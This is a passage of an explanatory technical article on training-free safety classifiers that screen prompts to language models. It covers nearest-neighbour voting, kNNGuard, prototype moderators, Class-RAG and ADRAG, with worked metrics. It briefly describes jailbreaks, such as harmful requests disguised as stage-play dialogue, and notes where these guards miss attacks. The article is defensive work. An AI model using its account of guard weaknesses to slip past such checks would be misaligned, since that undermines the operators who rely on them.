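# Training-free input safety classifiers for language models: adding new threats as data instead of retraining

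## What is a training-free safety classifier?

A safety classifier for a language model is a program that reads the text going into or out of the model and decides whether to let it pass. Companies use these classifiers because a model's training to refuse harmful requests sometimes fails, and people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around that training. Most safety classifiers are themselves language models trained on thousands or millions of labelled prompts, and getting one to recognize a new attack normally means retraining it. A training-free classifier instead recognizes attacks using a searchable store of labelled examples kept outside the model. Its operator adds a new attack to the store as a record, without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

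### Where the classifier sits and what it returns

A guard model is a classifier that runs separately from the main model. An input guard reads the user's prompt before the main model responds, and an output guard reads the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) reports that most production deployments now use both. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by Artificial Analysis in partnership with NVIDIA, notes that blocking a prompt at the input saves the cost of running the main model. However, an input guard can't detect harm that appears only in the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* gives the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in.

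Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, set the pattern for guards of this kind. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2, a general-purpose model with seven billion weights, meaning that they continued its training on a narrower task. Meta's in-house red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, and three quarters of these were used for training. Llama Guard takes as input a list of forbidden categories, such as criminal planning or self-harm, followed by the conversation. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, a second line with the codes of the violated categories. The probability it assigns to "unsafe" also serves as a score, so an operator can choose the threshold above which a prompt is refused.

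Training sets for guards have grown much larger since Llama Guard. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an input guard from the company Astroware AI that also predicts a verdict and a policy category. Its small version has 0.8 billion weights, about a ninth as many as Llama Guard, but the training corpus holds 1,259,451 prompt records, about ninety times as many as Llama Guard's. By Lenin and colleagues' count, 35% of the records are harmful prompts, 48% are harmless prompts written to closely resemble harmful ones, and the rest are ordinary requests. The developers report that, on seven benchmarks, the small version blocks 4.3% of harmless prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety evaluation, lists training sets of similar or greater size for two other guards: 1.19 million samples for Qwen3Guard and 2.80 million for YuFeng-XGuard.

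### Two ways to teach a guard a new attack

Suppose an operator notices that the guard fails to block prompts that ask for forbidden instructions as dialogue in a stage play. To retrain the guard, the operator's team collects more of these prompts, along with innocent requests for stage dialogue, labels them all, and fine-tunes the guard on them. Each step of fine-tuning makes a gradient update, a small change to the guard's weights calculated to reduce its errors on the labelled examples. Because every classification depends on the same weights, a change made for stage plays may also alter how the guard classifies medical questions, so the team tests the new version on old material as well as new before replacing the running guard.

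The alternative is ingestion, which means adding a labelled example to the store, or knowledge base. It depends on a way of finding the stored examples that resemble a new prompt, and a household case shows how that works. Someone types "How do I kill the porch lights?" into a smart-home assistant. A filter that looks for alarming words would stop at "kill", and Lenin and colleagues do list "kill the lights" among the phrases that set off false alarms when a guard scores responses. An embedding model turns the whole sentence into a list of numbers, its embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The list works like a map reference, except that it has hundreds of coordinates. A common measure of distance between two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine distance,

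d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 0 when the two point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

The knowledge base holds an embedding and a label for each stored example. The classifier computes the distance from the porch-light question to the stored examples and keeps the *k* closest, called the nearest neighbours. With *k* = 3, these might be "Turn off the hall lamp" (safe), "Why won't my garden lights switch off?" (safe) and "How do I kill my neighbour's dog?" (unsafe). One of the three is unsafe, so the score is 0.33. If the operator blocks inputs that score 0.5 or higher, the question passes.

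Suppose someone asks how to put the dog next door to sleep for good without its owner noticing. The classifier lets this through too, because only one stored example about harming pets is nearby. The operator labels the request unsafe, embeds it and stores it. The next request with similar wording will probably be near two unsafe examples, and two votes out of three are enough to block it.

Retraining and ingestion both begin when someone finds an attack and decides how to label it, and both should include a test before the change goes live. Ingestion skips the gradient updates and the model replacement, and it can start from a single example, whereas fine-tuning usually needs many. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) puts conventional retraining at several days to weeks, yet the paper's own fine-tuning run took less than 3.5 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor).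 If those figures are typical, most of the delay comes from collecting, labelling and checking rather than computation. An operator who keeps those steps when switching to ingestion will still have part of the delay.

Adding a record should require less testing than retraining. In a plain nearest-neighbour vote, a new record can change the verdict only on prompts that have it among their *k* nearest neighbours, whereas a gradient update can change the verdict on any prompt. The affected prompts still need checking, because a badly chosen record blocks nearby legitimate prompts as reliably as harmful ones.

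### How to measure a guard

Most measures that papers report can be calculated from four counts. The table below shows an invented test of 1,000 prompts, 70 of them unsafe.

| | Guard blocks | Guard lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Safe prompts | 24 | 906 | 930 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of blocked prompts that were unsafe, here 56 of 80, or 0.70. Recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the guard blocked, here 56 of 70, or 0.80. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.70 × 0.80 / (0.70 + 0.80), or 0.75. The 24 harmless prompts that the guard blocked are false positives, and the false positive rate is 24 of 930, or 2.6%. Accuracy would be misleading here because a guard that blocked nothing would be right 93% of the time.

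F1 also depends on the proportion of unsafe prompts in the test set. On a test of 500 unsafe and 500 safe prompts, the same guard, with the same recall and false positive rate, blocks 400 unsafe prompts and about 13 safe ones. Precision rises to 0.97 and F1 to 0.88. Comparing F1 scores from two papers therefore means little unless the test sets match.

All of these figures are for a single threshold, the score at which the operator starts to block prompts. Two other measures, AUPRC and AUROC, use the scores themselves, so they can't be calculated from the table alone. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. A guard that scored prompts at random would get an AUPRC equal to the share of unsafe prompts, here 0.07. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe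 prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Calculating it here means comparing 70 × 930 = 65,100 pairs. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5 regardless of the share of unsafe prompts.

Llama Guard does worse on ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a public chatbot, than on Meta's own test set, but the raw scores exaggerate the gap because the chance levels differ. Inan and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.945 for prompts in Meta's set and 0.626 on ToxicChat. Nearly half the prompts in Meta's set are unsafe, so random scoring would reach about 0.48 there. Roughly 7% of ToxicChat's test set is toxic, according to Artificial Analysis, so random scoring would get about 0.07.

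A guard can be very good at ranking unsafe prompts above safe ones and still have a poorly placed threshold. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces a guard called LLaDA-Guard, Qwen3Guard has the best average AUPRC, a measure of ranking, of the guards compared. Its overall F1 is nevertheless lower than LLaDA-Guard's, 82.75 against 84.91, because its fixed threshold wastes some of that ranking ability. The same problem arises when an operator updates a guard by adding data, because the new records shift the scores but the threshold stays the same.

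Attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that get a harmful answer from the main model despite the defence. If the 70 unsafe prompts are attacks and the main model refuses 9 of the 14 that get past the guard, five attacks succeed, a rate of 7%. Some papers also use the term when they test a guard without a main model. They then count every prompt that gets past the guard as a success, which here gives 14 of 70, or 20%.

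### Three meanings of "training-free"

Strictly, a training-free safety classifier is one that needs no gradient updates for the safety task, at the start or later, though the term is also used more loosely. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) runs a small bank of safe and unsafe prompts through an off-the-shelf language model and records its hidden activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. The system then classifies a new prompt using the bank entries with the closest activations and embeddings. *FORTRESS* (Chang and Tsai, 2025) combines a general instruction-following model with a search for similar examples and a test for statistically unusual text. Both systems use models that others have already trained, but neither trains them further for the safety task.

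Class-RAG has a language model judge each prompt alongside retrieved examples. Its developers fine-tuned this classifier once, but they update it by changing the examples it retrieves, so only its updates are training-free.

An even looser use of the term covers refitting a small classifier, such as a logistic regression, on embeddings from a model that stays unchanged. Logistic regression multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. With the 384-number embeddings that kNNGuard uses, the operator would fit 385 values, including a constant, compared with billions in a guard model. Fitting them takes little compute, but it is still training, and every new example can shift the boundary for all prompts.

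From here on, "training-free" has the strict meaning, but the other two designs remain useful as comparisons. Class-RAG can help show whether adding data can replace *re*training even when some initial training is worthwhile. The refitted classifier can help show whether avoiding gradient updates matters. If an operator can refit its 385 values almost as easily as adding a record, and gets better accuracy by doing so, avoiding gradient updates has little value in itself.

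Even classifiers in the strict category can involve some fitting to data. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) describes how kNNGuard rescales activations by the mean and spread of its bank and gives more influence to the model layers that best separate the bank's safe examples from its unsafe ones. Both calculations use simple formulas without gradients, but they fit the system to the labelled data, and adding a record to the bank changes them for every prompt.

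### What proponents claim

Of the claims made for training-free classifiers, speed has the most figures behind it. Chang and Tsai report an F1 of 91.6% across nine safety benchmarks at more than five times the speed of leading fine-tuned classifiers. Abdelfattah and colleagues report that kNNGuard is 2.7 times as fast as the best comparable guardrail and ten times as fast as a fine-tuned safety classifier. These ratios depend heavily on which guards are used for comparison. Mindgard, the security company that developed kNNGuard with Lancaster University, identifies the two slower guards in its article *kNNGuard* (2026). Llama Nemotron Topic Guard V1 takes 126 milliseconds per prompt and Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 takes about 455, compared with 47 for kNNGuard. Trained guards can also be fast. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana and colleagues (2026) report up to 17 times lower latency with a compact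 trained encoder whose accuracy approaches that of much larger guards. Some of the speed credited to the absence of training may therefore come from running a smaller model.

*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) argues that training a guard requires so much computing power and carefully chosen data that most users have to accept one of a few ready-made models. Chen and colleagues argue that a knowledge base needs only storage and an index, which cost little compared with training. This comparison leaves out the wages of the people who find and label the examples, which are an expense in both approaches.

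Proponents also say that the decisions can be inspected. When a similarity-based guard blocks a prompt, an operator can look up the records that produced the score and delete any that are mislabelled. An operator can't delete a single training example from a fine-tuned model's weights in this way. The records show which examples were close to the prompt, but why the embedding model placed them there is as opaque as the workings of a fine-tuned guard.

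The last claim is that one model can serve several policies, with a separate knowledge base for each customer or country. Ronchetti says fine-tuned guards need new data and more training when a policy changes, but some can adapt through changes to their prompt. In 2023, Inan and colleagues adapted Llama Guard to OpenAI's moderation categories this way. AUPRC rose from 0.837 to 0.847 when they supplied the category names, and to 0.872 when they added descriptions and two to four examples per category. Several newer guards are built to follow a policy supplied at the moment of use. On a test of adaptation to changed policies, *Shieldstral* (2026) reports F1 scores for two guards of this kind, 91.3% for its own three-billion-parameter model and 94.1% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B.

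So a knowledge base is probably more useful for handling new attacks than new policies. A written rule can forbid instructions for poisoning animals, but it does much less to help a guard recognise such a request inside a stage play. A stored example of that disguise may help the guard recognise it.

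## How can stored examples classify a prompt by similarity alone?

In the smart-home example, each of the three nearest neighbours had one vote, and the distances came from a single sentence embedding. kNNGuard, released in July 2026, also uses a vote but changes what it compares and how much each neighbour counts. Ronchetti describes the full procedure, which is short, including its default settings.

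### From prompts to hidden states

The operator starts with a bank of 100 labelled prompts, 50 that the application should allow and 50 that it should reject. kNNGuard runs each prompt through an unmodified language model. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as its input. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's hidden state reflects the whole prompt. kNNGuard saves this hidden state at nine evenly spaced layers. With Qwen3.5-4B, one of the two models Ronchetti tested, each prompt becomes nine lists of 2,560 numbers.

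kNNGuard normally puts an instruction before each prompt, telling the model to classify allowed inputs as on-topic and rejected ones as off-topic. The model never writes its answer, because kNNGuard uses only the hidden states from reading the prompt. Those hidden states probably contain some of the model's own judgement, so the comparison would depend on more than wording.

One of Ronchetti's tests supports this, although it concerns factual errors rather than safety. Given a passage, a question and an answer, kNNGuard had to detect whether the passage failed to support the answer. On short inputs, nearest neighbours in sentence-embedding space did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.52, while nearest neighbours among the hidden states reached 0.99. A right and a wrong answer to the same question may differ by one word in two hundred, which hardly changes the text's embedding.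 The hidden states can still reflect the difference when the model processes the passage with instructions to check the answer.

Hidden states can separate safe prompts from unsafe ones only if the model has learned to tell them apart. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* tested a related method on copies of OLMo2-7B saved at different points in training. Average F1 rose from 54% to 72% between one billion and 40 billion tokens of training text, but by only about 6 points over the next five trillion. Fine-tuning the model on example conversations then added about 10 points.

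### From hidden states to a verdict

Some of the 2,560 numbers may be large for nearly every prompt, and they would dominate any measure of distance. kNNGuard therefore standardises each number, subtracting its mean over the bank and dividing by its standard deviation over the bank. It treats a new prompt the same way, using the bank's means and standard deviations, and then finds the 13 bank examples at the smallest cosine distance. Each layer has its own 13 neighbours and its own score,

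s = Σ (yᵢ / dᵢ) / Σ (1 / dᵢ),

where *dᵢ* is the distance to neighbour *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if that neighbour is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. This is a vote in which each neighbour's weight is the inverse of its distance, so an example at 0.1 counts four times as much as one at 0.4. The score runs from 0, when every neighbour is safe, to 1.

kNNGuard then averages the nine scores, giving more weight to layers where the bank's two classes lie further apart. It measures this with the Fisher ratio,

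J = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / W.

The numerator of the ratio *J* is the squared distance between the average unsafe example and the average safe one. The denominator, *W*, measures scatter. It is the mean squared distance of the unsafe examples from their average plus the same quantity for the safe examples. Each layer's weight is proportional to *e*^*J*, so a layer with a ratio of 0.9 gets about twice the weight of a layer with a ratio of 0.2, since *e*^0.7 is about 2.

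kNNGuard computes a separate score with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small sentence encoder that produces the 384-number embeddings mentioned earlier. It embeds the bank and the new prompt without the instruction, then applies the same inverse-distance vote to the 13 bank embeddings nearest the prompt's.

To combine the two scores, kNNGuard treats each score's distance from 0.5 as its confidence. If one confidence exceeds the other by more than 0.1, kNNGuard uses the more confident score alone. Otherwise it averages the two scores, weighted by confidence. Suppose the hidden-state score is 0.80 and the embedding score is 0.45. The confidences are 0.30 and 0.05, so the result is 0.80. If the scores are instead 0.60 and 0.35, the confidences are 0.10 and 0.15, which differ by only 0.05, so the result is the weighted average (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.35) / 0.25 = 0.45.

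At a blocking threshold of 0.5, the blend gives the same verdict as whichever score lies further from 0.5. When the two scores fall on opposite sides of 0.5, the blend equals 0.5 plus the confidence of the higher score minus the confidence of the lower one, so it lands on the side of the more confident score. Blending therefore affects only rankings and verdicts at other thresholds.

Confidence here means that the nearby examples agree with one another, but they can agree on the wrong label. On harmful-content prompts of 257 to 1,000 tokens, Ronchetti found an AUROC of 0.809 for the embeddings alone, 0.682 for the hidden states alone, and 0.773 for the combined score. The operator would have got better results in this test by switching the hidden states off.

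### Results on topics and on attacks

Abdelfattah and colleagues tested kNNGuard in six domains. The guard enforces a topic in three of them (code instructions, code outputs and medical prompts). The other three are general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection, which is text meant to override an application's instructions to its model. kNNGuard's average F1 was 87.4%, compared with 82.7% for Llama Nemotron Topic Guard V1 and 79.2% for Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2, the two slower fine-tuned guards from the speed comparison. The false positive rate plus the share of unsafe prompts missed was 26.3% for kNNGuard, 44.2% for the Topic Guard and 35.9% for the Safety Guard. A guard that blocked everything, or nothing, would score 100% on this measure.

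kNNGuard scored much higher on topics than on attacks. Its F1 was 99.1% on code instructions, 99.3% on code outputs and 95.3% on medical prompts. Its average across all six domains was 87.4%, so the other three must average about 76.9%. That is lower than the Safety Guard's 79.2%, which covers only the safety-related domains.

The error rates suggest a wider gap. If 26.3% is also an average over six domains, the six totals add up to about 158 percentage points. The three topical domains can contribute at most about 15 of those points, given their F1 scores and false positive rates of at most 0.9%. The other three would then average at least 47%, compared with 35.9% for the Safety Guard. A guard with a total of 47% could, for example, miss a quarter of attacks and block more than a fifth of harmless prompts.

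kNNGuard probably does worse on attacks than the fine-tuned safety model, if the Safety Guard's averages cover the same three domains. Abdelfattah and colleagues caution that results for guards tested only on relevant domains are not fully comparable with the rest. They also report that kNNGuard balanced the two kinds of error most consistently in the security domains, where other guards did well on one and badly on the other. They describe its overall F1 as "competitive or superior", which is consistent with it scoring lower in some comparisons.

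Ronchetti's independent test also found only moderate accuracy on harmful content. On prompts of up to 256 tokens from Aegis 2.0, an NVIDIA collection that covers hate speech, violence, self-harm and other subjects, kNNGuard's combined score had an AUROC of 0.810 with Qwen3.5-4B and 0.746 with Gemma-4-E4B-it. Results were worse on long prompts.

For any method that relies on similarity, classifying prompts by topic is likely to be easier than detecting jailbreaks. A question about chest pain and a question about sorting a list differ in almost everything, and neither user is trying to hide the subject. Someone writing a jailbreak often tries to make the prompt look like a legitimate request, which places it near safe examples.

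### What one new record changes

The case for ingestion depends on what happens when the operator adds an attack that the guard missed. Consider a smaller version of the vote, with three neighbours and a threshold of 0.5. Suppose an attacker asks for a poison recipe as dialogue in a stage play. The nearest records are two innocent requests for stage dialogue, at distances 0.20 and 0.25, and an unsafe request for a recipe at 0.40. Their inverse-distance weights are 5, 4 and 2.5, so the attack scores 2.5 / 11.5, or 0.22, which is below the threshold, and the guard lets it through.

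The operator now stores a reworded copy of the attack, labelled unsafe, at a distance of 0.05 from the original. If the copy were identical, the distance would be zero and the formula would divide by zero, so working code needs a rule for exact matches. The new record has a weight of 20 and replaces the old recipe request among the three nearest records. The original attack now scores 20 / 29, or 0.69, and the guard blocks it.

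This update would have failed without the inverse-distance weights. The number of unsafe neighbours is one out of three both before and after the change, so an equal vote would give 0.33 each time.

The new record also affects prompts that the operator never considered. A drama student asks for a scene in which a character discovers that her tea is poisoned. The request is 0.10 from the new record and has safe neighbours at 0.20 and 0.25, so it scores 10 / 19, or 0.53, and the guard blocks it. The guard would also block any other prompt within about 0.11 of the record if its safe neighbours were at the same distances. The operator can correct this by adding a counterexample, a similar scene labelled safe. If the counterexample is 0.05 from the student's request, it replaces the safe neighbour at 0.25 and lowers the score to 10 / 35, or 0.29.

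| Prompt | Three nearest records | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, before the update | safe 0.20, safe 0.25, unsafe 0.40 | 0.22 | passes |
| Attack, after the operator stores a similar one | unsafe 0.05, safe 0.20, safe 0.25 | 0.69 | blocked |
| Student's request, after the same update | unsafe 0.10, safe 0.20, safe 0.25 | 0.53 | blocked |
| Student's request, after the safe counterexample | safe 0.05, unsafe 0.10, safe 0.20 | 0.29 | passes |

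The counterexample can also weaken the block on the attack. If the counterexample is 0.10 away from the attack, the attack's score falls from 0.69 to 0.57, which is still high enough to block it. If the distance is less than about 0.067, the attack gets through again. The operator therefore has to rerun both the original attack and the harmless prompts after every repair.

A single record has less influence in kNNGuard itself, which uses 13 neighbours. In Ronchetti's short factual-error tests, the average distance to the 13 nearest bank examples was about 0.7 in hidden-state space. Suppose a new unsafe record joins 12 neighbours that are all 0.7 from the prompt. If all 12 are safe, the new record must lie within about 0.06 of the prompt to bring the score to 0.5. If seven are safe and five unsafe, it only needs to lie within 0.35. One record can therefore change the classification where nearby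 examples are already mixed, but in a region full of safe examples it blocks little beyond near-copies of itself.

The new record must also change the result at enough of the nine layers, and the combined score must rise enough to block the attack. Suppose the record raises an attack's embedding score to 0.69 while its hidden-state score stays at 0.22. The hidden-state score is further from 0.5, so it gets more weight, and the combined score is 0.41. The attack still passes, but an operator who looked only at the nearest embeddings would think the update had worked.

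### Comparing with averages instead of neighbours

The vote among neighbours is what makes a guard respond strongly to a single record, and a guard can use hidden states without such a vote. The Latent Prototype Moderator, described in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, also reads the last token's hidden state at several layers. It averages the hidden states of all the safe examples, and separately those of all the unsafe ones. These two averages are its prototypes, and it assigns a new prompt to the class whose prototype is nearer. The current version is called the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator.

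It measures nearness by Mahalanobis distance,

d(h, μ) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where *h* is the prompt's hidden state, μ is a class average and Σ is the covariance matrix. The matrix records how much each number varies across the examples and which numbers tend to rise and fall together. If none of them did, the formula would amount to dividing each difference by that number's standard deviation before calculating an ordinary straight-line distance.

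Suppose hidden states had two numbers, the first with a standard deviation of 6 and the second with 0.5. The safe average is at (0, 0), the unsafe average at (6, 2) and a new prompt at (1, 2). The straight-line distance from the prompt is 2.2 to the safe average and 5 to the unsafe one, so the prompt looks safe. Measured in standard deviations, the distances are 4.0 and 0.8, so it looks unsafe. The result changes because, among all prompts, a difference of 5 in the first number is common and a difference of 2 in the second is rare.

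A guard can also get the Mahalanobis distance by transforming the hidden states first. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) does this to detect violations of an organisation's policy, which it treats as out-of-distribution inputs. It uses whitening, a linear transformation that gives every number a mean of zero and a variance of one and removes the correlations between them. The ordinary straight-line distance between whitened hidden states equals the Mahalanobis distance between the originals. kNNGuard's standardisation rescales each number but leaves the correlations in place. Removing them would be difficult with a bank of 100 prompts, because the covariance matrix for 2,560 numbers has about 3.3 million distinct entries to estimate. The Latent Prototype Moderator uses a much larger set of examples, an estimator designed to stay stable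 when data are limited, and one matrix for both classes.

Mahalanobis distance accounts for much of the method's accuracy. With hidden states from the last layer alone, replacing straight-line distance with it raised average F1 by 6 to 10 points in four language models. Using several layers added at most about 3 more points. The method combines the layers by fitting one weight per layer to the labelled data, with a penalty that drives many weights to zero. It therefore isn't strictly training-free, although the fitting is quick enough for an ordinary processor.

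With OLMo2-7B as the underlying model, the Latent Prototype Moderator averaged an F1 of 90.2% over eight benchmarks, compared with 88.9% for WildGuard, the best of five fine-tuned guards. On Llama, Mistral and Qwen3 models of similar size, the moderator scored between 86.0% and 88.3%, below WildGuard but above the other four. All five guards date from 2024 or earlier, so the comparison doesn't include newer ones such as Qwen3Guard.

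In another test, the moderator screened prompts for four language models and returned a plain refusal to every prompt it flagged. For the Mistral model, the attack success rate fell from 78% to 16%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.9% to 6.2%. The test prompts came from WildGuardMix, which also supplied the moderator's examples, so the attacks were similar in kind to the stored examples.

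A method that uses class averages adapts slowly to new kinds of attack. When the operator adds one example to a class of *N*, the class average moves 1/(*N* + 1) of the way towards it. Suppose every prompt lies on a line, with the safe average at 0 and the average of 500 unsafe examples at 10. The boundary is halfway between them, at 5, so an attack at 3 passes. Storing that attack as unsafe moves the unsafe average to 9.986 and the boundary to 4.993, so the attack still passes. The operator would need 667 records at 3 to bring the boundary down to 3, and the guard would then also block every harmless prompt between 3 and 5. In a vote among neighbours, one record at 3 could block the attack without blocking prompts near 5.

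The boundary behaves in much the same way for real hidden states, which have thousands of dimensions. Because both classes share a covariance matrix, the boundary at each layer is flat, as in logistic regression. New data can shift or tilt it but can't bend it around a small group of attacks surrounded by safe prompts.

The developers nevertheless say that their method can adapt to new threats with only a few examples, citing its competitive accuracy with as few as 1,000. They built the moderator from scratch with training sets of different sizes and tested it on prompts from the same collection. The experiment shows that the averages settle with relatively few examples when those examples resemble the test prompts, but it didn't test whether a few examples of a new attack can change the verdicts of a moderator that already holds thousands of others.

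Averaging responds slowly to new examples, which helps when one is mislabelled. If a reviewer labels a harmless scene from a play as unsafe, a vote among neighbours may immediately block similar scenes, while an average over 500 examples hardly changes. Averages therefore suit large collections with some unreliable labels, and neighbour votes suit small collections that someone checks carefully.

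An operator could also give each new attack its own prototype, since the formula works for any number of classes, although the moderator uses only two. A prototype built from a handful of stage-play attacks would take effect immediately because no older examples would dilute it. But each prompt is assigned to the class with the nearest average, no matter how far away it is, so the new prototype might also capture unusual harmless prompts that resemble none of the classes. To prevent this, the operator would need to set a maximum distance for the new prototype. A neighbour vote weighted by inverse distance also lacks such a limit.

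## How does a language model use retrieved examples to judge a prompt?

The neighbour vote blocked the drama student's request because it used only labels and distances, and her request was close to a stored attack. A language model can compare the two texts themselves and distinguish a request for a working recipe from a request for a scene. Language models can often learn a task from a few examples in their prompt, with no change to their weights. A guard can therefore retrieve the records most similar to the new text, place them beside it in a prompt, and have a language model classify the text.

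### Class-RAG's library and classifier

Meta's Class-RAG, from 2024, is an early and detailed version of this design. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means adding retrieved documents to a language model's prompt. Class-RAG combines an embedding model, a library of labelled examples, a search program and a classifier built on Llama-3-8B, a general-purpose model with eight billion weights. Each record in the library holds a prompt, its label, its embedding and a short explanation of the label.

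Chen and colleagues built the library from the 61,128 training prompts in CoPro, a collection from image-generator research that sorts prompts by concept. For each concept, they grouped the safe prompts into seven clusters with K-means. K-means assigns each embedding to the cluster with the nearest average, recalculates the averages and repeats until the clusters stop changing. They kept one central example from each cluster, then did the same for the unsafe prompts. This produced 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe records, 7,050 in all, or about one for every nine training prompts. Clustering keeps the library varied because near-copies of a prompt usually share a cluster and contribute one record. It can also lose an unusual prompt that shares a cluster with many ordinary ones.

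For each new prompt, the search returns the two nearest safe records and the two nearest unsafe ones, so the classifier receives examples of both labels even when the ten nearest records are all unsafe. Because a simple vote among these four would always tie, the classifier has to judge which pair the prompt resembles more.

The classifier's prompt starts with an instruction to check the new text against the examples. The four examples follow, with their labels and explanations, and the new text comes last. The classifier answers with a single token, "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it assigns to "unsafe" is the score.

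Class-RAG can be updated without training, but Chen and colleagues did fine-tune the classifier once, on CoPro prompts with retrieved examples attached. It learned to produce a verdict, then a citation of the relevant examples, then a few sentences of reasoning. Because the verdict comes first, the operator can save time by stopping the classifier after one token, so the citation and reasoning never appear in normal use. An operator can look up which four examples the classifier received, but not which of them affected the verdict.

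The stored explanations also need checking because they go into the classifier's prompt. A larger model, Llama-3-70B, wrote them after being told each prompt's label, so an explanation will usually support its label even if the label is wrong. In one example from the paper, the library labels a surgeon's "steady hand" guiding a scalpel as unsafe because surgery may encourage self-harm, but labels a "confident hand" doing the same thing as safe because the description is professional. Another record has an error message in place of its explanation.

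Class-RAG and a Llama-3-8B classifier that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned without retrieval both had an AUPRC of 1.000 on unaltered CoPro test prompts. Given labels like those on the surgeon prompts, the perfect scores probably mean that both classifiers had learned CoPro's labelling patterns. Retrieval made a difference only on altered text and on prompts from other collections.

Retrieved examples helped Class-RAG only when they were relevant. On I2P++, a collection on which classifiers trained on CoPro do badly, its AUPRC with no examples was 0.303, averaged over the original prompts and eight altered versions of them. Four examples from the CoPro library lowered it to 0.235. When the library also included records from I2P++ and a second collection, Unsafe Diffusion, AUPRC rose to 0.677 with four examples and 0.721 with eight. The differences were smaller on Unsafe Diffusion, which is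 closer to CoPro, but followed the same pattern. AUPRC there was 0.932 with no examples, 0.914 with four from CoPro, and 0.974 with four from the extended library.

Class-RAG adds four examples even if they are distant from the prompt. When nothing in the library resembles the prompt, these examples may make the classifier less accurate than it would be with none. A distance limit would let it judge such prompts without examples.

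### What happened when every label was reversed

Updating a guard through its records works only if the classifier follows them, even when they contradict what it learned in training. Chen and colleagues tested this by swapping the "safe" and "unsafe" labels throughout the CoPro library. They also removed the explanations, which would have contradicted the new labels, and then reran the CoPro test prompts.

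| Correct label | Prompts | Called unsafe before | Called unsafe after | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 8,184 | 3 | 8,145 | 99.49% |
| Unsafe | 9,076 | 9,076 | 7,961 | 12.29% |

The classifier changed its verdict on almost every safe prompt but on only about one in eight unsafe prompts. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training, which taught the model to recognise harmful content before they fine-tuned it. Their fine-tuning on CoPro's unsafe prompts may also have contributed.

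The 99.49% probably overstates how closely the classifier follows its examples. After the reversal, it labeled 93% of all the prompts unsafe. A classifier that defaulted to "unsafe" when given confusing examples would produce nearly the same table. Removing the explanations may have made the examples more confusing, since the classifier had learned from examples that included them. A run with the original labels and no explanations would have separated the two effects, but the paper doesn't report one.

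This result means an operator can use new records to block prompts much more reliably than to unblock them. Storing a missed attack as unsafe will probably stop close variants of it, but when the guard has wrongly blocked a harmless prompt, storing a similar one as safe may change nothing. In the neighbour vote, that same fix let the drama student's request through. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Class-RAG has difficulty following safe examples and plan to work on it.

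Mistaken blocks may be easier to lift than the 12.29% suggests. All the blocks that the reversed library lifted were correct, since the prompts were unsafe. The classifier's training may make it less likely to keep a block when the prompt is harmless. The classifier had initially blocked only three safe prompts, too few to test this.

The imbalance also has a benefit, which is that the classifier will probably keep blocking an attack that a reviewer accidentally labels as safe. Labeling a harmless prompt as unsafe is a more serious mistake, so new unsafe records need closer review than new safe ones.

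### Training a classifier to resist misleading examples

A retrieved example can mislead the classifier if its wording is similar to the prompt's but its meaning is different. In *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection*, Guo, Bian and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who writes that they don't like the colour black. The search may return a racist sentence with nearly the same words, labelled unsafe. ADRAG, the system they developed at Apple, trains the classifier to resist being misled by such examples.

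Retrieval can also supply facts that the classifier lacks. In a music app, a request for songs like "I Deserve to Bleed" looks like a sign of self-harm unless something indicates that this is a song title, which a stored example could do.

ADRAG starts with a teacher, a ModernBERT model with 395 million weights. ModernBERT is an encoder, a type of model that reads text but doesn't write it, and ADRAG adds a small component that outputs a probability for each label. Guo and colleagues trained the teacher on prompts with retrieved examples, then damaged the examples in four ways:

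- A second language model wrote misleading variants of them, some of which contradicted the original label.
- The search used other embedding models and other measures of similarity.
- The search accepted examples that were only loosely related to the prompt.
- The prompt and the examples acquired typing errors and changes in word order.

The teacher had to give the correct label with both the original and the damaged examples. Its training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, was

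L = L_clean + λ L_damaged,

where each term is the average of −log *p*, *p* is the probability that the teacher gives to the correct label, and λ sets how much the damaged examples count. Suppose the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 with good examples and 0.4 with misleading ones. The two terms are 0.11 and 0.92, so with λ = 1, most of the pressure to improve comes from the misleading case.

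The teacher then trains a smaller student, with 149 million weights, through distillation. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities as well as its verdicts. The mismatch for each prompt is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

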